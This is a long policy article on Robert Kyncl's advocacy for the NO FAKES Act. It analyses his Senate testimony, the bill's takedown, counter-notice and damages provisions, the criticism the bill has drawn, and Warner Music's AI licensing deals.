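# Robert Kyncl's Advocacy for the NO FAKES Act after His 2024 Senate Testimony

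## What Kyncl asked Congress for at the April 2024 hearing

The NO FAKES Act is a proposed United States law that would give every person a federal right over AI-made copies of their voice and likeness. The name is short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. Robert Kyncl, chief executive of the record company Warner Music Group, testified about an early draft before a Senate subcommittee on April 30, 2024, and continued to back the bill after its sponsors introduced it that July.

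Kyncl wrote in his *Written Remarks for the Record* (2024) that he had spent twelve years at YouTube and eight at Netflix before taking over Warner in January 2023. He has therefore worked at YouTube, which receives complaints about unauthorized music, and now runs a company that sends them. His views on what a platform can manage deserve some weight for that reason, though Warner stands to profit from a new right in its artists' voices.

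### Voice clones and the October 2023 draft

A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness, in a recording or image that the person did not make or approve. A voice clone is a digital replica of a voice, usually made by an AI model trained on recordings of the person. The standard example in this debate is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned vocals of the pop stars Drake and The Weeknd. The Office of Senator Chris Coons reported in *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill* (2023) that the song drew hundreds of thousands of plays within days and was heading for the streaming charts when the services removed it.

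A singer in Drake's position could look first to the right of publicity, the right under many state laws to control the use, chiefly commercial, of one's name, likeness or voice. But this right varies by state. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024), cited a count of 35 states that recognized it as of 2020. Those states differ on whether it covers only advertising or any use that profits the user, and on whether it protects everyone or only people whose identity already has commercial value. The right lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and possibly forever in Tennessee. States also differ on whether it covers imitations of a voice or only the real one, which is the most important difference for voice clones.

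Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the film studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), said three states, New York, Louisiana and Tennessee, had statutes on digital replicas in songs, films and other expressive works. Sheffner (2024) added in *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis* that the MPA knew of no claim under any of them.

In October 2023, four senators (the Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar, the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis) had proposed a national rule in a discussion draft, an unnumbered text circulated for comment. Lisa Ramsey, a University of San Diego law professor who also testified at the hearing, quoted its main clauses in *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey* (2024). To count as a digital replica, a computer-generated representation had to be "nearly indistinguishable" from the person's real voice,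 image or likeness, and had to appear in a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person never performed. The drafters put "nearly indistinguishable" in square brackets, which usually marks unsettled wording.

The draft made anyone who produced a digital replica without consent strictly liable, meaning they were legally responsible regardless of knowledge, intent or fault. Anyone who published or distributed a replica was liable only if they knew that the person depicted, or whoever held the rights, had not authorized it. The draft exempted news reports, documentaries, biographical works, criticism and parody from both rules. The right lasted for 70 years after its owner's death. The draft contained no procedure for getting a fake removed from a platform.

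### Kyncl's three conditions

In writing, Kyncl expressed appreciation for the senators' draft but did not quite endorse it, while he "strongly" supported two other measures, a House bill called the No AI FRAUD Act and Tennessee's new ELVIS Act. He then listed three things he said any effective bill must contain.

Kyncl first asked for an enforceable intellectual property right in a person's name, likeness and voice. The owner could license it on free-market terms, refuse to license it, or sue over unauthorized use. Classifying it as intellectual property matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Kyncl therefore concluded that Section 230 should not shield the creators of unauthorized deepfakes. In practice, the change would mainly affect the companies that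 host deepfakes, since Section 230 does not protect people from claims over their own content.

A record label can also acquire a property right. At the hearing, according to Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), Tillis asked why a license would not be enough, and Kyncl replied that artists should be able to choose between licensing the right and transferring it. He said recording contracts increasingly include likeness because labels employ the staff who send complaints to platforms, and they need the rights to act for the artist. That is a real administrative reason, but it does not explain why a label would need to own the right. Two witnesses who supported the bill wanted limits. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, suggested capping transfers made during a person's lifetime at perhaps seven years. The singer Tahliah Debrett Barnett, who records for Warner as FKA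 twigs, asked for time-limited licenses in her written answers, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)*.

Kyncl's second condition was that the law respect the First Amendment without exempting anything the amendment does not already protect. In his spoken testimony he warned against "loopholes that create more victims". He argued that AI can make people say things they never said or believed, and that this is not freedom of speech. This argument works well against deception, but it does not settle cases involving replicas that deceive nobody. Ramsey's objection was about such replicas in news reporting, entertainment or political messages, and she told the senators that the draft was overbroad and vague. Sheffner gave the example of *Forrest Gump*, which put dead presidents into scenes with Tom Hanks and needed no permission from their heirs.

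As a third condition, Kyncl's written testimony asked for deterrence through "meaningful consequences" for AI model builders and digital platforms that "knowingly facilitate" violations. At the hearing he said "knowingly violate", which on its face covers fewer companies, though he may just have been shortening his text. Both versions require knowledge, which was arguably milder for AI developers than the draft, because Ramsey read the draft's strict liability clause as broad enough to cover both the company behind a cloning tool and the user who typed the prompt.

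Kyncl also attached a longer list of measures to make all this workable, which went well beyond a right to sue over a finished fake. He wanted people to have to consent before anyone used their name, likeness or voice to train a model or generate output, and to be free to charge for that use. He also said AI developers should keep public records of their training material and label and watermark their systems' output, and that every distribution platform should recognize the marks.

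Kyncl's written testimony does not include the phrase "notice and takedown", which leaves the third condition incomplete. A platform with millions of uploads usually learns about a particular fake from a complaint, and Kyncl did not say what a complaint must contain or how quickly the platform must then act.

### How takedown works, and why a cloned voice can escape it

Notice and takedown is a rule that requires a platform to remove material once the affected person sends it a valid complaint. The American model is Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). A copyright owner sends the platform a notice identifying the offending file. If the platform removes the file promptly, it keeps its safe harbor, which protects platforms from liability if they meet set conditions. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, a formal reply that the material was lawful and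 should be restored. The platform then restores the file after ten to fourteen business days, unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

The procedure depends on someone owning a copyright, and nobody owns a copyright in the sound of a voice. Copyright protects a particular recording or composition but, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, does not forbid imitation. YouTube did remove "Heart on My Sleeve" on copyright grounds, but the alleged infringement was an unauthorized sample of another recording, not the imitation of Drake. If the song's maker had left out the sample and written everything else from scratch, it is hard to see what grounds there would have been for a copyright notice.

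Someone leaked 85 of Barnett's unreleased songs, and her label got them taken down. Ordinary copyright notices applied because the recordings were her own. She had also found songs online that presented her as collaborating with other artists, though she had made none of them. Copyright gives no obvious basis for a takedown notice against a new song that imitates an artist's voice.

### What Kyncl told the senators about platforms

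Blackburn asked Kyncl why existing law was not enough to get AI fakes taken down. He compared the existing framework to whack-a-mole and said there would be too many fakes for any individual to manage, so technology would have to manage them. He also said that streaming platforms pay artists out of a fixed pool of revenue, so a fake FKA twigs song that attracts listeners takes income from the real ones.

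Blackburn then asked whether platforms should be responsible for unauthorized fakes that they continue to distribute. Kyncl gave a qualified yes, according to Iyer's transcript. He said lawmakers and industry should first work out "conditions that they should meet", and platforms that fail to meet them should be liable. This is how a safe harbor works, though he did not use the term, and it is more accommodating than one might expect from the head of a record company. He wanted platforms to have the chance to cooperate, and said many already behaved well.

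Kyncl used YouTube as his model. Sheffner took this as a reference to Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files supplied by rights owners, who can then block a match or take its advertising revenue. Kyncl told Senator Richard Blumenthal that voices would need the same framework "on steroids", with watermarks to identify a file's origin and some measure of how closely it resembles the original. Rights holders and platforms would then negotiate commercial terms. He had in mind both removal and a market in which a detected clone might stay up and earn money for the person it copies.

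Kyncl conceded that Content ID matched exact copies and that voices would involve "many more shades of gray". Ramsey's written answers suggest the problem is harder still. People sometimes sound alike, and even a perfect detector of voice clones could not determine whether the singer had agreed. Barnett, who performs as FKA twigs, had spent the previous year building an AI version of herself that speaks French, Korean and Japanese in her own voice. A filter that removed every clone of her would remove that one too. The watermarks might help with honest users, but as Ramsey told Blumenthal, someone trying to impersonate a person will not apply one.

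### Tillis's question and the answers

Coons had opened the hearing by listing the main points raised in comments on the draft, the first of which was whether to add a takedown structure like the DMCA's. Tillis followed up in writing, asking whether the draft, which he described as "currently a strict liability bill", should have a notice and takedown provision. That description fit only the clause on producing replicas. The draft required knowledge for platforms that host replicas, which made the question more pressing because a knowledge rule needs some account of how a platform acquires that knowledge.

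Barnett wanted immediate removal and legal consequences for platforms that failed to act. She doubted that the platforms would have taken down the 85 leaked songs if they had faced no liability for leaving them up.

Graham Davies, head of the Digital Media Association (DiMA), which represents the large streaming services, thought liability belonged with whoever made a fake or first released it, since they know whether anyone gave consent. A service with more than 100 million tracks cannot know the chain of rights behind each one. Davies asked for two protections if Congress insisted on making services liable (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Graham Davies*). A service should be liable only if it actually knew that the material was on its site and was unlawful, and it should have complete immunity if it removed what a notice identified. He also wanted the law to provide that a notice does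 not by itself establish knowledge. Otherwise, he argued, the person who complains would decide what is lawful. That is a fair worry, but his solution would leave the notice procedure with little force, because a service that ignored a notice could later argue that it had not really known and would lose only an immunity it might never need.

Davies also cited "Heart on My Sleeve" as proof that services already remove fakes quickly, but the example is weak because YouTube had a copyright reason to remove the song.

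Ramsey agreed with Davies that a platform should be liable only if it has actual and specific knowledge of a particular replica, not just general awareness of misconduct. But under her proposal, a platform that receives a valid notice and fails to remove the replica in good time may be liable for contributing to the violation. Of the answers, hers comes closest to giving Kyncl's "knowingly" a practical meaning. That July, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a similar standard in *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), calling for a federal law against the "knowing distribution" of unauthorized replicas.

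The sharpest disagreement was over counter-notices, which SAG-AFTRA opposed. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, Crabtree-Ireland called instead for "notice and stay down", which adds a duty to keep copies of removed material from reappearing. He said that when the union sent notices about content it owned, users with no rights to it frequently replied with baseless counter-notices, betting that the union would not pay for a lawsuit. He gave no figures, but the incentive he described is plausible, and an ordinary person with a cloned voice is even less able to sue than a union is.

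Ramsey feared that an impostor could claim to be the person depicted and have that person's own authorized video removed. Copyright and trademark owners can often point to a registration, but no government register shows who owns a voice. Asking people to upload a passport or driver's license would create privacy problems, and the document might be forged. She therefore wanted complainants to declare under penalty of perjury that they were the person depicted or acted for them. She also wanted uploaders to be able to reply, and platforms to be free to restore material immediately, without the ten-day wait, when a complaint was abusive or frivolous.

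Ramsey seems to have the stronger argument on this point. Under Crabtree-Ireland's proposal, a wrongly accused uploader's only remedy would be to pay to go to court, an expense he objected to when victims had to bear it. A victim facing a determined liar would still have to pay for a lawsuit under Ramsey's proposal, though.

The MPA took a position between them. Sheffner supported a takedown process if it adequately protected speech, and warned that people who dislike how a post depicts them would use meritless notices to censor it. He opposed copying Section 512, citing the Copyright Office's finding that it had not achieved the balance Congress intended. Davies had told the hearing much the same, reasoning that Congress designed the process for copyright. Ramsey was content to use the Section 512 process as a starting point.

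Kyncl did not address counter-notices at the hearing. When Ramsey argued for them, Tillis asked whether anyone disagreed, and the transcript records no reply. That silence is weak evidence of agreement, because Crabtree-Ireland was at the same table and later objected in writing. The bill that the senators introduced in July 2024 required a platform to take down a replica when the right holder sent notice. It had no counter-notice procedure until the revised version of May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

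## What the bill would require platforms to do

The senators introduced the NO FAKES Act three times between 2024 and 2026 and rewrote the takedown duty each time. The *NO FAKES Act of 2024* required the broadest removal. The *NO FAKES Act of 2025* narrowed that duty and set the penalties that critics now object to most. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, in the version the Senate Judiciary Committee approved that June, let uploaders file a counter-notice. Under all three, platforms must follow the takedown procedure to keep their safe harbor and may have to pay damages if they don't.

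### Which services must answer a notice

The 2026 text puts the heaviest duties on upload platforms, meaning sites and apps like YouTube and TikTok that mainly show the public what users post. These platforms must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. They become liable only once the agent has received a valid notice or a court order, or if they deliberately avoid receiving one. Search engines, app stores, cloud storage companies and similar services can join the same system by registering an agent.

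A subscription music service that takes its catalog from labels and distributors rather than from the public faces a less strict rule. It is liable only if it actually knows that a track is an unauthorized digital replica, or willfully avoids knowing, and it can still escape liability by removing the track as soon as feasible. This is close to what Davies requested for streaming services in 2024, and it has the same gap because it omits the 2024 bill's provision that a notice could give a service actual knowledge. "Heart on My Sleeve" ran on both YouTube and Spotify, and under the 2026 text Drake's label would probably find it easier to act against YouTube than Spotify.

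### From notice to removal

The person depicted can send a notice, as can anyone who has licensed or inherited the right, or an agent acting for them. So can a record company that has an exclusive recording contract with the artist. Warner could therefore send a notice about a clone of one of its singers without owning any right in the singer's voice, which would meet most of the administrative need Kyncl cited for letting artists transfer that right. All three versions of the bill forbid such transfers during the artist's lifetime and generally limit licenses to ten years.

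The sender of a valid notice must sign it, on paper or electronically, name the person depicted, identify the material well enough for the platform to find it, and give contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the material is an unauthorized replica. Since 2026, the bill has also required the sender to state a good-faith belief that none of its main speech exceptions applies, and an agent to swear to its authority under penalty of perjury. Someone who claims to be the person depicted does not have to swear to anything, so an impostor could send a notice without an oath. Ramsey had wanted an oath from every complainant.

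The platform must then remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" for that platform, and tell both sides that it has done so. No version of the bill sets a deadline in hours or days. A small site with one moderator would presumably get longer than YouTube, but courts would have to decide how much longer.

The rule on copies changed the most. The 2024 bill required a platform that hosted a replica to take down "all instances" of it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this would inevitably lead to automatic filters that censor lawful speech. The 2025 bill instead required platforms to keep removed material from reappearing, using digital fingerprints to identify it, and the 2026 text keeps this rule. A computer calculates a fingerprint from a file, and the fingerprint will almost certainly never match a different file. The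 bill's example is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files produce the same string, but even the smallest change produces a completely different one. Platforms may use another technique if it is equally certain.

This stay-down duty is narrow. It applies only to matching files that someone uploads after the platform has processed the notice, so the complainant has to point out any copies already online. A user who trims two seconds off a cloned song would defeat a hash, and much of the whack-a-mole that Kyncl complained about would continue. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) argued that the bill would essentially require filters that look for anything that might be a digital replica. The bill's text does not support that reading, because it rules out any duty to monitor beyond what the takedown procedure requires. A more plausible worry is that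 a platform might install broader filters out of caution.

Since 2025 the bill has also required app stores, cloud services and other companies that opt into the system to have a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". It doesn't require this of upload platforms, even though most repeat violators would probably be found there. A company that fails to close a particular account risks liability only for what that account posts.

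The 2025 bill also added a subpoena provision. A complainant who submits the notice and a sworn statement of purpose can ask a court clerk to order a platform to identify an uploader. EFF objected that no judge reviews the request and that people already use a similar procedure in copyright law to unmask their critics.

The three versions compare as follows.

| | July 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026, committee version |
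|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a host must remove | All instances | The material in the notice, plus later uploads with the same fingerprint | As in 2025 |
| Repeat violators | No rule | Account-closing policy for services that opt in | As in 2025 |
| Set damages against a platform | $5,000 per violation, with no cap per work | $25,000 per work with a good-faith effort; otherwise $5,000 per instance, up to $750,000 per work | As in 2025 |
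| How an uploader contests removal | Sue the sender within 14 days | As in 2024 | Send a notarized counter-notice |
| Minimum penalty for a false notice | $5,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, also for a false counter-notice |
| Making a replica without publishing it | A violation | Not a violation | Not a violation |

### What 200 copies of a cloned song would cost

Under the 2026 text, an upload platform that leaves a cloned song up after the singer sends a valid notice, and has made no good-faith effort to meet its obligations, would owe $5,000 for each further copy or transmission. For 200 of them, that would come to $1,000,000, but the bill caps the amount at $750,000 per work. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) gave the same maximum.

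A platform that has made a good-faith effort can still be liable, for example if a reviewer wrongly rejected the notice. It then owes $25,000 for the song, however many copies there were. A platform that removes the song promptly and meets the other safe harbor conditions owes nothing, even for plays before the notice arrived. The person who uploaded the song owes $5,000 if they knew it was an unauthorized replica.

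The singer can claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the song if that total is higher than these amounts. Courts can add punitive damages for willful violations. A plaintiff who wins also recovers attorney's fees, while a platform that wins recovers them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith.

The bill does not define "transmission", but the word probably covers a single stream. If so, a song would reach the $750,000 cap after 150 plays following the notice. The 2024 bill had no such cap, so a platform that did nothing could in theory have owed $5 billion for a million plays. Under the newer formula, if people play the song only three times, a platform that made no effort owes $15,000 and a diligent one owes $25,000, though this hardly matters for a song with any audience. More importantly, the $25,000 applies to each work, so a diligent platform that misjudged 200 different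 songs would owe $5 million.

### Tools built to clone a particular person

The 2024 bill made it a violation to knowingly produce an unauthorized replica, even if nobody else heard it. The 2025 bill dropped that rule and made the distributors of certain cloning tools directly liable. A tool is covered if it is primarily designed to produce unauthorized replicas of a "specifically identified" person, if it has little other commercial use, or if its distributor markets it for that purpose. An unauthorized downloadable model of Drake's voice would qualify, but a general voice generator would qualify only if its maker promoted it as a way to clone Drake. Otherwise, the maker would have a safe harbor against claims over what users did with it.

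A company that distributes prohibited tools would owe at least $25,000 for each one, and an online service that has made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $750,000. Sites that exist mainly to distribute such tools could not use the platform safe harbor.

*The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) about the 2025 bill, warned that the rule could catch small developers whose models sometimes produce a voice like a real person's. This overlooks the words "specifically identified". A model that occasionally produces a resemblance is not primarily designed to copy anyone in particular.

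### News, documentary, satire and parody

A replica that falls within one of the bill's exceptions is lawful even if someone sends a notice about it. The 2026 text exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage if the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it. It also exempts replicas in documentaries and historical or biographical works, including partly fictionalized ones, and in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Fleeting uses are exempt too, as are advertisements for works that qualify. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

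The documentary exception has a major limit: it does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part. FIRE gave the example of a fourth-grade teacher showing the class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, and argued that the video's realism would expose the teacher to damages. The 2026 bill added an exemption for accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they act without commercial aims, so that teacher would now probably be safe. A filmmaker who uses a replica to fill a gap in archive footage would still face the risk. A caption might prevent the false impression, but the bill provides that a disclaimer is no defense, and it is unclear how a court would reconcile the two rules.

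The committee added an exemption from liability for purely coincidental resemblance to a person who has no public recognition, or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. The exemption does not cover a synthetic voice that happens to sound like a famous singer.

### Why critics expect platforms to remove too much

When a notice arrives, a platform has to apply these exceptions quickly and often without knowing the facts. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued before the committee vote that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 forces platforms to remove material when in doubt. FIRE predicted that platforms would "delete first and ask questions never". EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and others signed a letter urging the committee not to advance the bill.

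The pressure to remove material comes from the difference between either figure and zero, which is what a platform owes if it takes the material down. Nothing in the bill makes a platform pay an uploader for removing something lawful. NetChoice's comparison of the two figures slightly misses the point, because the gap between them rewards a platform for building a working complaints system, which is hard to object to. If a moderator is 95 percent sure that a clip is lawful parody, leaving it up has an expected cost, before legal fees, of $1,250 at the lower figure and $37,500 at the higher one, and very few clips earn a platform that much.

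Under the bill, a platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believes that something is not a digital replica. It can therefore leave up a tribute singer's recording, in which the voice is entirely human, at modest risk. EFF points out that the platform has no such protection if it reasonably believes that an actual digital replica is satire, parody or news. EFF is right about the text, and political speech is most at stake in these cases.

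A platform that has made a good-faith effort would owe $25,000, so EFF overstated the risk when it warned that any platform that guesses wrong faces up to $750,000 per work. But the bill does not define a good-faith effort, and a complainant would surely argue that a platform that deliberately left a replica up after a valid notice had not made one.

### The sponsors' reply and the 2026 counter-notice

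The sponsors say that the exceptions protect speech and that the 2026 revision strengthened this protection. Coons told the committee that the bill was a "real compromise", according to Roll Call. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office presented the new counter-notice as a safeguard for free speech.

The bill also penalizes false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is an unauthorized replica owes $25,000 per notice, or actual damages plus certain legal costs if that total is higher. Under the 2026 text, failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation, which should discourage politicians from sending notices against obvious parody. EFF replied that the new remedies are too weak to deter a malicious sender. That objection is reasonable, since the uploader must sue to collect. The 2025 bill expressly covered the uploader's legal costs,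 but the 2026 text awards costs to the "recipient" of a false notice, which, read literally, means the platform.

Before 2026, the bill let an uploader contest a removal only in court. Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) pointed out that an uploader who missed the 14-day deadline for suing had no formal way to get the material back. Under the 2026 text, the uploader can instead send the platform a counter-notice. The platform forwards it to the complainant and waits at least 14 days. If nobody with standing sues, the platform can restore the material and keep its safe harbor. This is an improvement because a platform can restore a parody without risking $25,000 if its judgment is wrong.

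However, platforms do not have to restore content after a counter-notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that the content "is restored" if no one sues within 14 days, but the procedure applies only when a platform "opts to replace" what it removed. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, also quoted the phrase "opts to replace." A platform that ignored every counter-notice would lose nothing under the bill. The software trade group SIIA supports a federal right over digital replicas, but its witness Mohr, in *Digital Replicas & Judicial Site Blocking*, praised the copyright procedure for sparing platforms from judging the merits of a dispute. An optional procedure leaves that judgment to platforms, and the easiest course for them is to leave the material down.

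As reported, the bill's text requires the uploader to sign a counter-notice on paper, in person, before a notary, while the complainant can sign electronically. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* noted that copyright law accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice. The uploader must also make a statement under penalty of perjury, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and supply an address and telephone number, which the platform passes on to the complainant. These requirements might well deter an anonymous satirist from filing a counter-notice.

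Having to sign a counter-notice in person before a notary would probably discourage many of the baseless ones that Crabtree-Ireland had complained about. But a notary checks the signer's identity and cannot tell whether a video is parody. Identity is more often in doubt when someone claims to be the person depicted and asks for a removal, yet the bill does not require a notary for those requests. Meanwhile, the material stays down for at least 14 days after the counter-notice, which is long enough for a joke about the week's news to become dated.

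## What Kyncl and Warner said as the bill was introduced and reintroduced

Kyncl endorsed the NO FAKES Act each time the senators introduced it, in July 2024, April 2025 and May 2026. He did not mention notices, removal or counter-notices in any of those three statements. He praised the bill as a compromise between technology and the arts and told Warner's investors that it would help the company earn money from licensing.

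### The endorsements of 2024 and 2025

On July 31, 2024, the day the senators introduced the bill, Kyncl thanked them for their "thoughtful crafting" and said it "strikes the right balance" between AI-powered creativity and every American's control over their own image and voice. Music Business Worldwide's *Artists and major music companies applaud introduction of 'landmark' NO FAKES Act* printed the statement in full. The statement was warmer than his testimony three months earlier, when he reserved his strong support for two other measures. He did not comment on the takedown procedure the senators had added since his testimony.

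The sponsors reintroduced the bill on April 9, 2025, and Kyncl joined them at the Capitol with the country singer Randy Travis. Travis had lost his voice after a stroke in 2013. Warner Music Nashville helped him release "Where That Came From", which used an AI model to recreate his singing with his approval. In remarks read by his wife Mary, Travis said this was very different from "someone else stealing my voice", according to Millman and Kilkenny of *The Hollywood Reporter*. The song suited Warner's case because it was a sympathetic use of AI and a Warner product.

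In his statement that day, Kyncl said the bill showed what can happen when "tech and creative industries come together" and that he looked forward to helping pass it "this year". The RIAA, the trade association for American record labels, published his statement in a press release (RIAA, 2025). The RIAA also said in the release that platforms could avoid liability by promptly removing deepfakes, a point Kyncl did not make in his statement.

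A year earlier, Kyncl had asked for "meaningful consequences" for AI model builders and platforms that knowingly facilitate violations. He may have dropped the demand because the bill now met much of it, with damages of up to $750,000 per work. He also had reason to be tactful, since YouTube's global head of artists, Vivien Lewit, was at the event and OpenAI supported the bill too.

YouTube is also one of Warner's biggest customers. *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* (Boles, 2026) reported that YouTube supplied 14% of Warner's $7.437 billion revenue in the year to September 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. This gives Kyncl a reason to avoid a public quarrel with YouTube, though he had been nearly as conciliatory toward platforms at the hearing.

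### What he told investors

Kyncl was more direct about the commercial side on Warner's earnings call of May 8, 2025. He said the bill would protect people against deepfakes "while setting up a licensing framework paving the way for new revenue streams", as Music Business Worldwide reported. He raised it while discussing how to increase the value of music, and suggested it could be a "blueprint" for rights in name, image, likeness and voice around the world. Warner Music Group's transcript, *WMG Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), shows that his prepared remarks on the bill did not cover platforms' removal duties.

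The term "licensing framework" somewhat overstates what the bill would do. It would make a license necessary for many uses and limit how long a license can last, but it sets no prices and creates no body to issue licenses. Warner and its partners would have to build the licensing market themselves. Kyncl also called the bill "the same legislation" he had testified for in 2024, although only the discussion draft existed then and the senators had since changed it considerably.

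### "Legislate, litigate, license"

At a Bloomberg conference on October 8, 2025, Kyncl described Warner's AI strategy as "3 L's": license, legislate and litigate, "in that order preferably". Music Business Worldwide's *WMG is 'like Marvel for music' and 4 other things we learned* also quoted him as saying that anyone who wants to train AI on Warner's content must license it.

On November 19, Kyncl set out the policy in a blog post, now in the order "legislate, litigate, license". Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely* reprints the post. Warner would lobby for laws that set "clear guidelines", sue "to halt bad actors", and use licensing, which Kyncl still favored as "the most powerful way to shape the future". He did not name the NO FAKES Act in the post.

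He also listed three conditions for any AI deal. The partner must commit to licensed models, the payment must reflect the value of music, and no new AI song may use an artist's or songwriter's name, image, likeness or voice unless that person has opted in.

This opt-in is narrower than the consent rule he had proposed to Congress, which also covered training. The 2025 promise covers only the songs a model generates. On its face, it would allow a model to train on a singer's recordings without the singer's agreement, as long as it did not produce new songs in the singer's voice. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy of "legislate, litigate and license"* (2025) predicted that, for this reason, the promise would not satisfy creators' groups. The UK's Council of Music Makers had already demanded explicit consent for training after Universal, the largest record company,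 made a similar commitment.

According to the same article, Warner may have little choice about the opt-in. Record contracts mostly cover copyright and usually give a label no broad rights over an artist's image or personal data, so Warner and its AI partners could face claims if they did not ask artists first. Kyncl had told the senators that contracts increasingly include likeness, but older contracts presumably do not.

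Warner announced two AI agreements on the day of the post. One settled its copyright suit against Udio, which generates songs from text prompts, and licensed Warner's recordings and compositions for a new Udio service. Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) quoted the companies as saying that the service's models would train on "licensed and authorized music". The other was a partnership with Stability AI to develop tools for making music. The same day, news broke that the startup Klay had reached agreements with all three major record companies, including Warner.

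Suno, the market leader in AI song generation, was still in litigation with Warner at the time. Within a week the companies settled and signed a license, which Kyncl called "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone" in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*. His description of the opt-in now included artists' compositions as well as their voices and likenesses.

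The Suno agreement has the closest connection to the NO FAKES Act. It allows Suno to let users make songs with the voices, names and likenesses of Warner artists who opt in, according to the law firm CMS's *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025). This resembles the market for voice clones that Kyncl described to senators in 2024.

### Statements in 2026

Kyncl came closest to discussing platforms' duties in a March 3, 2026 letter to shareholders, which Music Business Worldwide published in full. He wrote that "every major distributor should be able to recognize" copyrights and rights in name, image, likeness and voice, respect the permissions attached to them, and divide revenue accordingly. He argued that distributors' huge investments in AI infrastructure made this possible.

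That is a much larger task than meeting the bill's stay-down duty, which covers only exact copies of removed files. Recognizing a singer's voice in a new song would require the stronger version of Content ID that Kyncl had described at the hearing. He presented it to shareholders as an industry standard. Dividing revenue implies that many of the songs would stay online. In the letter, he also cited his 2024 testimony with FKA twigs as an example of Warner's work with policymakers.

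On April 30, 2026, *TIME* named Warner one of the 100 most influential companies. Warner Music Group (2026) attributed this to its AI partnerships and its "steadfast advocacy for critical safeguards such as the NO FAKES Act". Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group named to TIME's list of 100 Most Influential Companies* reports that *TIME* described Warner's approach as combining lobbying for the bill with licensed AI deals and opt-in clauses. Kyncl told *TIME* that companies like Warner should stand up for artists and songwriters, and "do it together with AI companies".

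Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced the revised bill on May 20, 2026. Kyncl, in a statement printed in RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026), called the bill a "bridge between the tech and creative industries" and again looked forward to its passage "this year". The RIAA mentioned the new counter-notice process in its summary, but Kyncl did not mention it in his statement, so his position on counter-notices is as unclear as it was after the hearing.

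In a September staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Kyncl called licensing the "most effective lever" for protecting artists and songwriters, but said that legislation and litigation still mattered. The month before, Warner had joined Sony Music in suing the AI company Anthropic for alleged theft of intellectual property.

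Kyncl was still Warner's chief executive in late November 2026, when Lind (2026) quoted him in *The Biz* on the company's first quarter with more than $2 billion in revenue. He is due to give a keynote at the CES 2027 technology show, according to the Consumer Technology Association's *Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl to Cover the Future of Music* (2026).

### What the bill is worth to Warner

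A company has little reason to pay for a voice if it can lawfully imitate it for free. Warner Music Group already maintains, in its undated *WMG Statement Regarding AI Technologies*, that AI developers need an express license from Warner and any other rights holders to use its artists' voices or likenesses. But Warner would struggle to enforce this everywhere in the United States because of the gaps in copyright and state law.

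Suppose Suno charges users to make songs in the voice of a Warner singer who has opted in, while a rival offers an imitation of the same singer for free. Under the bill, Warner could have the rival's songs taken down from upload platforms. The rival would also be liable if it had designed or marketed its tool to clone that singer. This would make Suno's license and Warner's share of the proceeds more valuable. In *The Next Music Asset*, Fohrman and Mestel (2026) told clients of the law firm Paul Hastings that the bill could reshape music licensing and investment.

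The sums are still fairly small for a company of Warner's size. In his March letter, Kyncl said Suno had 2 million subscribers paying $12.50 a month, or $300 million a year. Warner does not receive all of that, and even the full amount would equal about 4% of its 2026 revenue. Growth is the larger attraction. In August 2026 Kyncl told investors that AI licensing would "contribute materially" to growth in subscription streaming revenue from that October, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*. He also expected Spotify and others to introduce paid AI features that let fans remix songs.

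However, Warner's AI business does not depend on the NO FAKES Act. Warner signed all four AI agreements without it, and its leverage over Suno and Udio came from copyright suits about training, which do not depend on any right in a voice. Warner does have a commercial interest in the bill, which would mainly help it sell voices and likenesses, which copyright protects least.

### What it offers everyone else

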